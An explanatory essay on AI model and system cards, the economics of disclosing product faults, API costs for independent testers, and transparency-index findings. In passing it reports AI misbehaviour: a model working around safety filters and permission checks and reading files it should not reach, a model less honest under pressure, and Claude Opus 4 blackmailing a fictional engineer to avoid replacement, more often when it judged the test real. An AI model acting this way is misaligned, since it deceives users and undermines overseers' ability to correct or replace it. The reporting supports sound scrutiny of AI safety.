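# How AI companies disclose their models' limitations, and how paid API access shapes independent testing

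## Model cards, paid access and the case for candour

When a company releases a large AI model, it usually publishes a model card or a system card. A model card lists the model's intended uses, test results and known limits. A system card is longer and also covers the safeguards around the model. Outsiders who want to check these documents mostly have to use the model's API, which lets their software send text to the model and receive answers, and the company charges them for the text in both directions. Critics think developers should describe the weaknesses themselves, since they know their models best, instead of selling outsiders the means to look for them.

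Suppose a researcher suspects that a model gives less careful advice about medicines in Welsh than in English. The model's system card, some 200 pages long, reports scores for medicine and for languages but not for the two together. So the researcher writes 2,000 questions, translates them and buys API credit. The company charges by the token, a unit of text about three quarters of an English word long. If each question takes 500 tokens and each answer 1,000, the 4,000 exchanges use 2 million tokens of input and 4 million of output. At the prices in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, one pass costs $176. Answers vary from run to run, so a careful tester might want five passes, which would cost $880. That money goes to the company that built the model, and even if the suspicion proves right,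 the researcher won't know whether the company had found the same problem months earlier.

### From two pages to two hundred

The model card began as a response to failures that buyers had no good way to learn about beforehand. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and she and others went on to show that such systems made disproportionately many errors on groups such as darker-skinned women. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, proposed that every released model come with a one- or two-page record.

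"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposes nine sections: the model's basic details, its intended uses, factors likely to affect performance (such as who is in the picture, the camera and the lighting), the choice of metrics and the reasons for it, the evaluation data, the training data, the results, ethical considerations, and caveats. It recommends reporting results separately for different groups of people and for combinations of groups, because a good average can hide a bad result for, say, older women. It also recommends listing unsuitable uses, an idea taken from warning labels on food and toys.

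The paper includes two sample cards. The first is for a program that detects smiles. The authors report that it wrongly labelled older men as smiling more often than it did other groups, and that their test photographs had no labels for race or skin type, although other researchers had reported skin type as a source of errors. The second card covers two versions of a classifier that scores online comments for toxicity. The early version performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". The later one did much better, which the authors took as a reason to write a new card for each release.

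Mitchell and colleagues were modest about what model cards could achieve, and their paper introducing the format already contains much of today's criticism of company documents. They did not ask companies to reveal proprietary training techniques. They wrote that a card's usefulness "relies on the integrity of the creator(s) of the card itself", doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards well enough to prevent misleading ones, and recommended outside audits alongside them.

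The next format was the system card. Samadi (2026), in *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability*, traces the public-facing kind to Meta, which published a prototype in 2022 for the ranking of Instagram's feed. The feed combines many models with ranking rules, interface choices and company policy, so a card for any single model leaves most of it out. OpenAI brought the term to large chatbots in March 2023 with the system card at the back of its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). More than fifty experts took part in the testing for that card, by Samadi's account, and OpenAI warned readers that its examples were selective and many of its evaluations incomplete. Companies still use different names for these documents. Google calls its own model cards even where they contain much of the same safety material, and Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) point out in *Blueprints of Trust*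 that Microsoft publishes "Transparency Notes" with a similar purpose.

Model cards then grew longer. A reader can infer from a card's length how much a company tested, but not what it left out. Anthropic's card for Claude 3.5, in June 2024, had six pages of assessment, and its card for Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, had more than 200, according to Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026). *System Card* (2025), by the programmer Simon Willison, puts the Claude 4 card of May 2025 at 120 pages, nearly three times the length of the card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Claude 4 card has 36 pages on frontier risks, 29 on alignment (roughly, whether the model behaves as its makers intend) and two on evaluations by outsiders.

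The information is also scattered, so anyone who wants to call a weakness undisclosed has to check several places first. OpenAI's web hub, *Deployment safety*, holds system cards alongside updates and addenda to earlier ones. The introduction to GPT-5.2 in OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* refers readers to two previous cards for most of the company's approach to safety. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 lists corrections made two days after release, including fixes to charts that named the wrong version of the model. Anthropic describes further quirks in *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide for programmers, such as turns that end before the work is done and coding agents that repeat existing code instead of merging it.

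### What counts as a limitation

Here, "limitation" means a known failure, an untested area or a deliberate restriction. Any of these can make a model less able or less safe than a user might assume.

A known failure is a fault that the developer has observed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is "less honest under pressure than recent Claude models", in that it more often follows instructions to assert something false when the harm looks small. OpenAI disclosed in its card for GPT-6 Astra that the model's "monitorability", roughly how well an overseer can catch misbehaviour by watching the model work, was lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

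Skin type in the smile detector's card is a clear example of an untested area. With large models, the gaps can be less clear. Anthropic tested whether a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run an online influence campaign, and the model scored within the range that the company associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. But the targets were simulated people, and the test had become too easy to separate strong models, so Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive. The test left open how well the model would manipulate real people.

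Some limitations are restrictions that developers add deliberately. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable, the version Anthropic sells to everyone, has filters that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic acknowledges that the cybersecurity filters will also block some harmless requests. Another option is a fallback, which passes flagged requests to a weaker model. In the blog post *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a system card review, Mowshowitz complained that a "(sometimes comically) broad range of biological questions" sent users of Fable 5 to the older Claude Opus 4.8.

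The distinction affects how much disclosure one can fairly ask of a developer. A developer may honestly not know about a failure, and no company can test everything, though it can say what it skipped. It does know about any restriction it built. All three matter to the businesses that adopt these systems. Sidhpurwala and colleagues at the software company Red Hat consider the limitations section perhaps the most useful part of a card, because an adopter who knows where a system is weak can add a guardrail or a human check there.

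### What an API customer gets

A request to an API contains the customer's text, some settings and the name of a model, such as "claude-fable-5". The company's computers split the text into tokens, and the model produces its answer one token at a time. The company sends back the answer and charges for both the input and the output. Output costs more than input, five times as much at the prices on Anthropic's *Claude Fable* product page. The page also lists a 90% discount on input that the company has stored from an earlier request, which helps a tester who sends the same long instructions thousands of times. Rate limits, which cap how many requests or tokens an account may send in a given period, can stretch a large test over days.

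Customers can identify the model only by the name in their request. Some names refer to one fixed version and others to whatever the company currently serves. A company can also make a silent change, altering the model or its settings behind a name without telling anyone. The API may also behave differently from the consumer product. Anthropic found that the standing instructions given to Mythos 5.1 on its own website improved the model's handling of harmful requests, so a researcher who uses the API without those instructions tests something slightly different from what the public uses.

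AI companies withhold much of what their models produce from customers. In an article, the technology publisher O'Reilly listed the restrictions in place when GPT-5 and Claude 4.6 were recent. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI returned only summaries of a model's step-by-step reasoning, and OpenAI required a government ID even for those. Anthropic had stopped letting customers write the opening words of a model's answer, a technique called prefilling. Google returned probabilities for only the 20 most likely next tokens, OpenAI returned none for its GPT-5 models, and Anthropic had never returned any.

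Testing costs more when token probabilities are missing. If a model answers a yes-or-no question directly, a tester who can see the token probabilities needs only one request to measure how strongly it leans towards yes. Otherwise, the tester has to ask repeatedly and count the answers. If a share *p* of *n* answers is yes, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), so measuring an evenly split answer to within five percentage points takes about 385 paid requests.

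Companies have reasons to restrict their APIs. The more an API returns, the easier it is for a competitor to cheaply train an imitation on the output, a practice called distillation, and prefilling gives attackers another way to attack the model. The O'Reilly article grants both points but argues that companies could screen prefilled text with the filters they already run and offer a separate, more advanced API to customers who need one.

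### Four levels of access

Most outside researchers use the public API, which gives them black-box access. They can send inputs and read outputs, but they cannot see the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) or its internal workings. They must also accept the terms of service, the contract and usage policy that govern what they may test. A subsidised API offers the same access, with free or discounted credit for researchers whose applications the company approves, so more people can afford to test the model.

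Special access means access to something ordinary customers cannot buy, such as an unreleased model, a version without safeguards or internal documents. Organisations in biomedicine and cybersecurity can apply to Anthropic for Mythos 5.2. OpenAI planned to let a group of testers use GPT-6 Astra for advanced cybersecurity work before anyone else. Some independent evaluators, meaning people or organisations outside the developer who test its model, receive versions of Claude that Anthropic has not trained against harmful behaviour. For its September 2026 card, Anthropic ran many of the tests on Mythos 5.1, so people with ordinary accounts, who can buy only Fable, cannot repeat them exactly.

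Researchers who download a model's weights can run it on hardware they choose. They can inspect its full reasoning and every token probability, prefill its responses easily, and be sure that nobody swaps the model halfway through an experiment. They pay for computing instead of tokens. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release the weights of their flagship models, so researchers must either buy access to the systems at the centre of this dispute or ask for it.

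### The argument for candour

The critics' case can be put as four premises and a conclusion.

1. The developer knows more about its model's limitations than anyone outside.
2. It has a commercial reason to say less than it knows.
3. Outsiders who want to check mostly have to buy access from the developer.
4. A seller who knows of such limitations, and takes money from the people searching for them, owes those people disclosure unless it would do more harm than good.
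5. Therefore developers should disclose the limitations they know of, apart from those whose disclosure would do more harm than good.

The evidence for the first premise is good. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in its September card in-house. It also monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, and in fewer than 0.01% of responses it caught the model working around safety filters or permission checks, or starting helper programs with those checks switched off. An outsider would need about 30,000 responses from the right kind of task to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-10,000 event at least once. The developer's advantage has limits, though. An outside partner observed Mythos 5.1 exploiting a flaw in its test environment to read files it should not have reached.

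The commercial motive is more doubtful, since Mitchell and colleagues expected candour to attract customers who want to compare models before choosing one. The premise about payment is only that testers, who know less about a model than the company does, bear the cost of finding its faults. It doesn't require that companies hide faults to sell more tests, and $880 would be a weak motive for doing so. The moral force of the argument depends on the fourth premise and on the unstated assumption that companies now disclose too little.

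The companies' most direct answer is that they already publish a great deal, including findings that embarrass them. That is true, so part of the argument is now about how they disclose rather than whether they do. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* criticises Anthropic for reporting declines in safety quietly beneath a reassuring headline, and finds something similar in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, accepts Anthropic's judgement that the newer model falls short of its higher threshold for biological risk, but asks what score would have crossed it.

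Companies also answer that some details would help attackers or rivals. OpenAI cited both "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" when it left out GPT-4's size, computing power, data and training method. But those details describe how OpenAI built the model, and a company can tell users where a model fails without revealing them. The argument is much stronger for withholding a working method of defeating a safeguard than for withholding the fact that a model gives bad advice in Welsh.

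Independent testing can look exactly like misuse. A researcher measuring how readily a model writes attack code has to send the same requests a criminal would, and the company often has little besides the request to tell them apart.

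## Why a company would reveal or hide its model's weaknesses

Under certain conditions, a seller who knows its product's faults does best by revealing all of them, even if no law requires it. This is one of the best-known results in the economics of information, and it contrasts with the critics' assumption that a developer gains by saying less than it knows. AI models meet those conditions rather badly, but the result is still a useful starting point because each way it fails corresponds to a different reason for silence.

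### Lemons and apples

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) describes the underlying problem. Owners of used cars know whether their cars are good and buyers don't, so all the cars sell at one price. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 (Akerlof used 0 to 2), an owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times that. Every car ought to be sold. But at a price of 60, only owners who value their cars at 60 or less will sell. The average car on offer has a quality of 30, which is worth 45 to a buyer, so nobody pays 60. At 45, owners of the better cars drop out, and the average car is worth only about 34 to a buyer. At any price *p*, the average quality is *p*/2 and buyers will pay at most 0.75*p*, so no cars sell.

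Sellers of good products would like to prove that their products are good. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, asked what happens when buyers can check a seller's claims afterwards at no cost. In his example, a merchant sells boxes that hold up to 100 apples. He is not allowed to lie, but he can say nothing, or say something vague such as "at least six apples". A buyer who hears "at least six" should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. A buyer who hears nothing should assume that the box is empty. The merchant can work this out too, so he states the true number. He does so even though he is a monopolist who will never meet the customer again, which should be the ideal situation for hiding things. On this reasoning, a law against lying is enough to make sellers disclose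 what they know about quality.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same conclusion for a salesman who holds several pieces of data and chooses which to show. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", treating anything withheld as very bad news, so the salesman's best response is to withhold nothing. Economists call this process unravelling, because the best sellers disclose first, then the next best, and so on down. Milgrom notes that the result holds only if the buyer can check both the data and a statement like "I have reported everything I know."

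### The arithmetic of silence

A hypothetical market of AI developers shows how unravelling works and how easily it stops. Each developer's model has a quality between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. The developer knows its model's quality and can either prove it or stay silent. Buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect.

Suppose every developer starts out silent. Buyers expect average quality, so they pay 50. Any developer with a quality above 50 loses money by staying silent, so it discloses. The developers still silent are between 0 and 50, so buyers pay 25 for their models, and those above 25 disclose too. The price of a silent developer's model falls to 12.5, then to 6.25, and keeps halving towards zero. In the end, only a developer with a quality of zero has nothing to gain by disclosing.

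If disclosure costs 10, perhaps in staff time, developers below some cut-off *t* stay silent, and buyers pay them the average for that group, *t*/2. A developer at the cut-off does equally well whether it discloses and keeps *t* − 10 or stays silent and gets *t*/2, so *t* = 20 and the bottom fifth stay silent. In *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a review of this literature, Dranove and Jin (2010) credit the general result to Grossman and Hart and to Jovanovic. Jovanovic also showed that if cost is the only obstacle, forcing everyone to disclose does more harm than good.

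Naive buyers have a larger effect. Suppose disclosure is free again, but half the buyers assume that a silent developer's model is average and pay 50, while the other half reason correctly and pay *t*/2. A silent developer that sells equally to both groups earns an average of 25 + *t*/4. At the cut-off, a developer earns the same amount by disclosing, so 25 + *t*/4 = *t*, and *t* is about 33. A third of developers now hide, and the naive buyers pay them 50 for models with an average quality of about 17. If disclosure also costs 10, the cut-off rises to about 47.

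Sellers of bad products can also benefit from staying silent when some other sellers don't know their own product's quality. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied company managers who keep forecasts from shareholders. If some managers have no information, one with bad news can pass for one of them. Suppose that model quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, that half of all developers don't know their model's quality and can't prove that they don't know, and that buyers all reason correctly. For every 100 uninformed developers, whose models average 50, there are 100 informed ones. Informed developers with quality below *t* stay silent; there are *t* of them, and their models average *t*/2. The average for everyone who stays silent is then (100 × 50 + *t* × *t*/2)/(100 + *t*). A developer at the cutoff does equally well by disclosing or staying silent, so this average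 must equal *t*. That gives *t*² + 200*t* = 10,000, so *t* is about 41. Even if only one developer in ten is uninformed, informed developers with quality below about 24 stay silent.

### Where AI models depart from the theory

Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind unravelling. Their evidence comes mainly from healthcare, education and finance, so applying the list to AI is an extrapolation, though mostly an easy one. One assumption is that quality lies on a single scale, but a model's quality has many dimensions. A company that buys a model to write code won't pay less because the card doesn't cover medical advice in Welsh.

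Verification is a bigger difficulty. Grossman contrasted the weight of a diamond, which anyone can check, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A benchmark score is fairly easy to check if the developer publishes the test, but a statement that testing found no serious problems is closer to the doctor's claim. For qualities that buyers can't check, Grossman proposed a warranty against breakdown, since a motorist can see that a car has stopped even if he can't judge how well it was built. But Dranove and Jin note that warranties are uncommon in professional services, because customers struggle to judge the service even after receiving it. Someone who follows a model's advice about a medicine and stays ill would have much the same trouble judging whether the advice was bad.

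Dye's argument fits AI closely, because when a system card doesn't mention a weakness, a reader can't tell whether the developer hid it or never found it. A developer can't claim ignorance of a restriction it built, though, such as the one in Claude Fable 5 that users couldn't see. A developer may also choose not to look for weaknesses. Dranove and Jin describe work by Matthews and Postlewaite and by Shavell, which found that a duty to publish test results can lead sellers to test less when testing is costly. Their example is a drug company that limits its studies of side effects. In *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, Ezell and Bucknall see precedents in the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries, where companies influenced which research was done and who saw it. They argue that AI developers may have similar incentives, but this doesn't show that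 any particular developer acts on them.

Milgrom's less famous result may describe system cards better than the famous one. If a buyer can take in only *k* of the salesman's *N* pieces of data, there is an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the *k* most favourable and the buyer, knowing this, assumes the rest are no better. A developer with hundreds of test results and a launch announcement with room for ten is in a similar position. Few customers will read the full card, which may run to 200 pages.

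*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that only four of 13 companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at release. If buyers punished silence as the theory requires, most developers would report their risks. The index suggests that many don't because capability scores help to sell a model, whereas reporting risks could bring lawsuits from customers harmed by them.

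*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how buyers behave. Participants completed tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews, and could delegate decisions to one of ten AI systems, some of them "lemons", or low-quality systems. Without information, they used the systems too little when lemons were rare and too much when they were common. Showing each system's accuracy, but not the quality of its data, helped enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons. With full information, participants avoided the bad systems, but delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and so lost about 20% compared with delegating everything. The experimenters chose what to reveal, so the study can't show whether sellers would volunteer the same information. It suggests that even well-informed buyers can be too wary of a good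 product.

### Testing as a public good

Outsiders can test a model themselves, but they have little financial incentive to. Economists would call a published test result a public good, because one person's use of it leaves no less for others and the tester can't easily charge the people who benefit. The Welsh medicines test cost $880 in API fees. Suppose 500 clinics would each gain $10 from knowing the result. Together they would gain $5,000, but no clinic would spend $880 to gain $10, and each would rather wait for another to pay.

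Selling the results privately doesn't solve this. Dranove and Jin cite an argument by Durbin that people who never buy a restaurant guide can still see the queue outside the restaurant it recommends. News that a model fails at something should spread at least as easily. *Consumer Reports* has nonetheless published product evaluations since 1936, so the market supplies some testing, particularly where one test is useful to millions. Other testers charge the seller. The forerunner of Underwriters Laboratories began testing electrical devices for a fee in 1894. Bond issuers choose and pay the agencies that rate their bonds, which gives the agencies a reason to be generous, since a disappointed issuer can go elsewhere.

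Developers have often already run the tests that outsiders want to run. Publishing the results would add little cost and save outsiders from paying to repeat the tests. *On closed-door AI safety research* makes a related complaint that safety teams at different companies probably duplicate one another's unpublished work. It attributes most of the secrecy to harmless causes such as lack of time, and some of it possibly to commercial ones. Repeating a test can still be useful, however. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) points out that a company may prefer tests too lenient for its own model to fail, while an outsider has no such preference.

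### Reasons to speak and reasons not to

Reputation can give a seller reason to maintain quality even without unravelling. Rasmusen (1989), in *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs*, summarises a model by Klein and Leffler in which sellers keep quality high because they expect profitable sales later. An API provider that bills the same customers every month has many later sales to protect. But reputation works this way only if customers can connect a failure with the product, and Dranove and Jin observe that a motorist whose brakes wear out early may not know whether to blame the car.

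Business customers have more expertise and more at stake. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that negotiates access fees with companies competing against one another. The provider benefits from investing in safety even if accidents don't directly damage its reputation, presumably because customers will pay more for a model that causes them fewer losses. How much it invests depends strongly on the competition. The paper is about making models safer, but customers can pay extra only for safety they can see, so they also have a reason to ask for disclosure.

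Liability gives a company reasons both to reveal a danger and to hide it. If someone is hurt, a company that knew of the danger and gave no warning will find its silence hard to defend. But a published warning is evidence that the company knew. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) worried about developers that disclose a risk before they have a remedy, and thought that without legal protection, developers might have strong reasons to suppress such risks.

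Companies may also withhold a model's weaknesses to prevent misuse, not just to avoid embarrassment. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that reporting biological safety tests could draw attention to ways of misusing AI. It proposes three tiers of reporting, with less detail for the public than for more trusted readers. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) gives a reason to doubt how long secrecy will help, at least with software flaws. Announcing a flaw lets attackers exploit it against users who haven't installed the fix, but as AI makes flaws easier to find, attackers will find them even without an announcement.

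Trade secrecy justifies withholding less than it may seem to. Dye counted as proprietary any information whose disclosure might change a company's future earnings. A model's weakness would qualify simply because customers might leave if they heard about it, so the definition is a poor guide to what a company may fairly withhold. Companies have a better case for keeping their test methods secret. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* notes that evaluators often make a model more capable at the task they are testing, so a full account of their methods could help a rival.

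Publishing a test can also spoil it. Later models may train on the questions and answer from memory, or recognise the situation and behave differently. Willison quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far more often when it wrote in its reasoning that a fictional scenario was real. A developer can publish the result and keep the questions private, but then outsiders can't check the claim, and unravelling depends on such checks.

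### The blackmail disclosure of May 2025

Anthropic had first reported the blackmail on 22 May 2025, when it released Opus 4. The model's system card was Anthropic's first to include a detailed alignment assessment. In one test, the model acted as an assistant at a fictional company and read emails implying that a newer model would replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. The testers also prompted it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions. It often threatened to reveal the affair, in 84% of runs according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail*. Anthropic had designed the scenario to elicit blackmail, which NDTV's *Anthropic's New AI Model Blackmails Engineer Having An Affair To Avoid Shutdown* mentioned in the article but not in the headline.

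Other headlines were similar. Axios ran *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025), though the article mentioned further down that the model began with less drastic efforts. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, holds a copy of HuffPost's *Amazon-Backed AI Model Would Try To Blackmail Engineers* (2025), although the engineer in the test was fictional. In *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, Goldman (2025) described a backlash on social media, mainly over another test in which the model reported apparent wrongdoing to the authorities. Goldman praised Anthropic's openness and feared that the reaction would make other companies less forthcoming.

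Other developers' models shared the weakness. Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude 4 You* that OpenAI's o3 would do the same "with far less provocation", and Anthropic later got other companies' models to attempt blackmail too. *Claude 4 You* also quotes David Manheim comparing Anthropic to the only car company that publicly counts the people its cars kill. Such a company would look extremely unsafe, but it would have the clearest incentive to reduce that number.

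Unravelling requires people to think worse of companies that say nothing, but much of the public reaction was the opposite. It also requires people to read a disclosure correctly. In the invented market where half the buyers are naive, silence earns about 33. A better-than-average developer with a quality of 60 would normally disclose, but if buyers misread its report as evidence of a quality of 30, it does better to stay silent. Bad news can also hurt a whole industry. Dranove and Jin use this to explain why every cigarette maker was reluctant to discuss long-term harm, even though some cigarettes were less harmful than others.

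It is much less clear that the episode harmed Anthropic. The evidence that it did consists of headlines and angry posts, whose writers weren't necessarily API customers. Goldman's examples of reticent rivals don't show that the reaction deterred anyone, because both predate the blackmail story. Google had published its Gemini 2.5 Pro card weeks after releasing the model, and OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a card in April. Anthropic kept publishing after the story. It released a partly redacted report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4, with an outside review by the evaluation organisation METR (Anthropic, 2025), and its May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8 still covered high-stakes misalignment. Outsiders can't count how many companies saw the headlines and decided to keep a similar result to themselves.

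## What studies of model and system cards find

In 2025 and 2026, several groups compared what AI companies publish about their models with lists of things a user might want to know. Their samples ranged from 13 companies to 500 models. The groups broadly agree that developers document models' capabilities better than their failures. They disagree about which developers are most open, sometimes by a very large margin, mostly because they measured different things.

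### A hundred yes-or-no questions

Researchers at Stanford and other universities began the longest-running of these efforts, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in 2023. (A foundation model is a large model that people adapt to many uses.) The researchers ask 100 questions about a developer and its flagship model, and award one point for each piece of information the developer makes public.

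*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* has 34 questions about how the developer built the model, 30 about the model itself, and 36 about its use after release. Only five of these 100 questions are classed under risks. Earlier editions had a separate group of questions on limitations, but the 2025 edition includes these under risks and gives no score for limitations alone. A developer that disclosed all its model's known weaknesses but nothing else would therefore get a very low score.

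The index team asked 23 companies to submit reports in 2025, and seven agreed. For six others, including Anthropic and xAI, the team wrote the reports itself from public documents, using an AI agent as a second searcher. Most of the remaining companies declined, and one said this kind of transparency didn't suit a company that sells to other businesses. Two team members scored every answer separately. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion. Each company saw its draft scores and could dispute them or supply more information. On average, companies clarified or corrected their answers to about 19 questions and gained nearly ten points.

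These replies catch mistakes, but they also mean that a score partly measures how much effort a company puts into dealing with the researchers. The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the other six averaged 25. Some of that gap probably reflects real differences in disclosure, because the first group also averaged more points (4.6 to 3.5) on six questions that depend on something anyone can look up, such as a change log.

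The table shows every company in the 2025 edition, with its earlier scores where it has them.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 32 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Alibaba | – | – | 26 |
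| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 |
| Midjourney | – | – | 14 |
| xAI | – | – | 14 |
| Average of all companies scored that year | 37 | 58 | 41 |

(One passage of the 2025 paper gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, but only the figures in the table produce the published average.)

The companies that sell mainly to other businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) averaged 68 points, while those that sell to both businesses and consumers averaged 30. This fits the economic argument that business customers have more reason to ask for information and more ability to use it. All four business-focused companies wrote their own reports, which raises their scores, but Google, Meta and OpenAI also wrote theirs and averaged only 36.

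### Why the average fell by 17 points

Most of the drop in the average score from 58 to 41 over a year and a half came from changes in which companies were scored, rather than from companies becoming more secretive. The five developers that left the sample after 2024 had averaged about 63, while the four that joined in 2025 averaged 21.5. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell from 55 to 49, so changes in the list of companies account for about 11 of the 17 points.

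The questions also changed. Only nine of the 100 stayed the same, 55 were new, and the team reworked the other 36, often to make them stricter. For example, a developer could earn a point in 2024 with any clear description of several capabilities, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically optimised for in the later stages of training. A company that published the same information in both years could therefore lose points. Anthropic and Mistral also wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025.

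The remaining six points are also spread unevenly across the companies. Meta and Mistral lost 66 points between them, while the other seven gained 11 in total because IBM's and Writer's scores rose. Mistral's flagship changed from a model with downloadable weights in 2024 to a closed one in 2025. Still, seven of the nine companies scored lower, and some disclosed less. OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025. Its GPT-4 system card explained how reviewers and automated filters enforced its usage policy, but its o3 card had much less on the subject. AI21 Labs stopped giving the size of its training data, and Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. The lost information was mostly about how companies build and police their models, with little about the models' faults.

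The rise in 2024 also calls for caution. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) used the same 100 questions as in 2023 but, for the first time, asked companies to submit reports. Information that companies had never published before accounted for 14.2 points on average, about two thirds of the increase. Anyone can now read this information, so it counts as disclosure, but companies disclosed it because researchers asked. The share of companies that agreed to submit reports has since fallen from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

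### Test results that nobody can repeat

In the 2025 results, 12 of the 13 companies had published tests of their model's capabilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM had released the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat them. No company adequately reported how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers can't tell how much of a score comes from memorization.

Companies disclosed less about risks. Nine listed the risks they had considered, but only four published risk tests at release, and only IBM published one that others could reproduce. Eight companies described the safeguards they had trained into their models. Three of them (Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published evidence of how well the safeguards worked, but none published enough for anyone to check it.

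A yes-or-no score can't measure how useful a disclosure is. IBM received one point for answering the question about risk tests with seven scores, including 0.87 for deception and 0.81 for leaking personal information (higher is better). Anthropic received the same point for a 120-page system card. IBM's scores are easy to compare with another model's results on the same test, but a clinic can't learn from them what sort of request makes the model reveal a patient's details.

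Some companies explained why they withheld information. Anthropic answered 27 questions by saying that the information was proprietary and that secrecy protected its competitive advantage. Google argued that attackers who knew its data sources could poison them, and that rivals could use figures for computing power to help reconstruct its methods. These reasons, like OpenAI's for withholding details of GPT-4, apply to information about how a company builds a model, an area where most companies lose many of their points, but not to information about where the model fails.

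### Headings, keywords and machine graders

Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) looked at far more models in much less depth. For *AI Transparency Atlas*, they examined 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and marked each of 11 categories of information as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. About 65% covered safety evaluation, about 60% covered bias, and about 20% covered interpretability, meaning how far people can understand the model's workings. According to a caption in the paper, coverage of safety-critical categories is "often" below 50%, but interpretability is the only one with a figure that low in the text. The more serious problem is that many cards mentioned limitations, bias and safety tests, but few described them in detail.

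The cards were also hard to compare. They used 947 different section names, and information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them. A reader or a researcher's software searching for "limitations" might miss the same material under another name.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a card, and 75.2% of the models had fields about safety. Many of those fields held only a general disclaimer, such as a warning that the model may generate harmful content, with no description of tests or observed failures. The researchers also counted safety-related keywords. The count was no higher for more popular models and depended mostly on the developer. This suggests that customers don't punish developers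 for silence, which unravelling requires them to do, but the evidence is weak because the keyword count includes disclaimers as well as test results.

Mamirov and colleagues also tried automating the exercise. Their software searched the web for documentation on 50 models, and three language models voted on whether each item was detailed, mentioned or absent. The researchers gave safety information extra weight. The total cost was under $3. The largest gaps were in deception, hallucination (confident statements that are false) and child safety. Each was worth 4 points out of 100, so the 50 models together could lose at most 200 points in each category. They lost 148 for deception, 124 for hallucination and 116 for child safety. By this measure, public documentation for the typical model gave little or no detail about how often the model deceives people.

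The software rated xAI's documentation at about 80%, among the best of any provider. In the same month, the Transparency Index gave xAI 14 points out of 100, its joint lowest score, and none at all for risks. Both ratings can be defensible, because the index scored Grok 3, an earlier model than the Grok 4.1 whose documents Mamirov and colleagues reviewed, and a third of its questions are about data, computing power and other things that xAI mostly keeps secret. But the three language models that graded the documents may also have been generous, and a vote among them wouldn't correct a mistake they all made. When the index team used an AI agent to search for documents, it found useful material that people had missed, but also passages that only looked relevant, and someone who knew the subject had to separate the two.

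All of these scores measure what a developer wrote, so a card with every heading filled in could still be wrong. Finding the errors requires someone who can test the model or see internal evidence, as METR could when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report in October 2026. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for summarising published test results, includes its own completeness score and a warning about "safetywashing", in which a developer presents a high score for documentation as evidence of careful testing.

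### Half a million words and few shared tests

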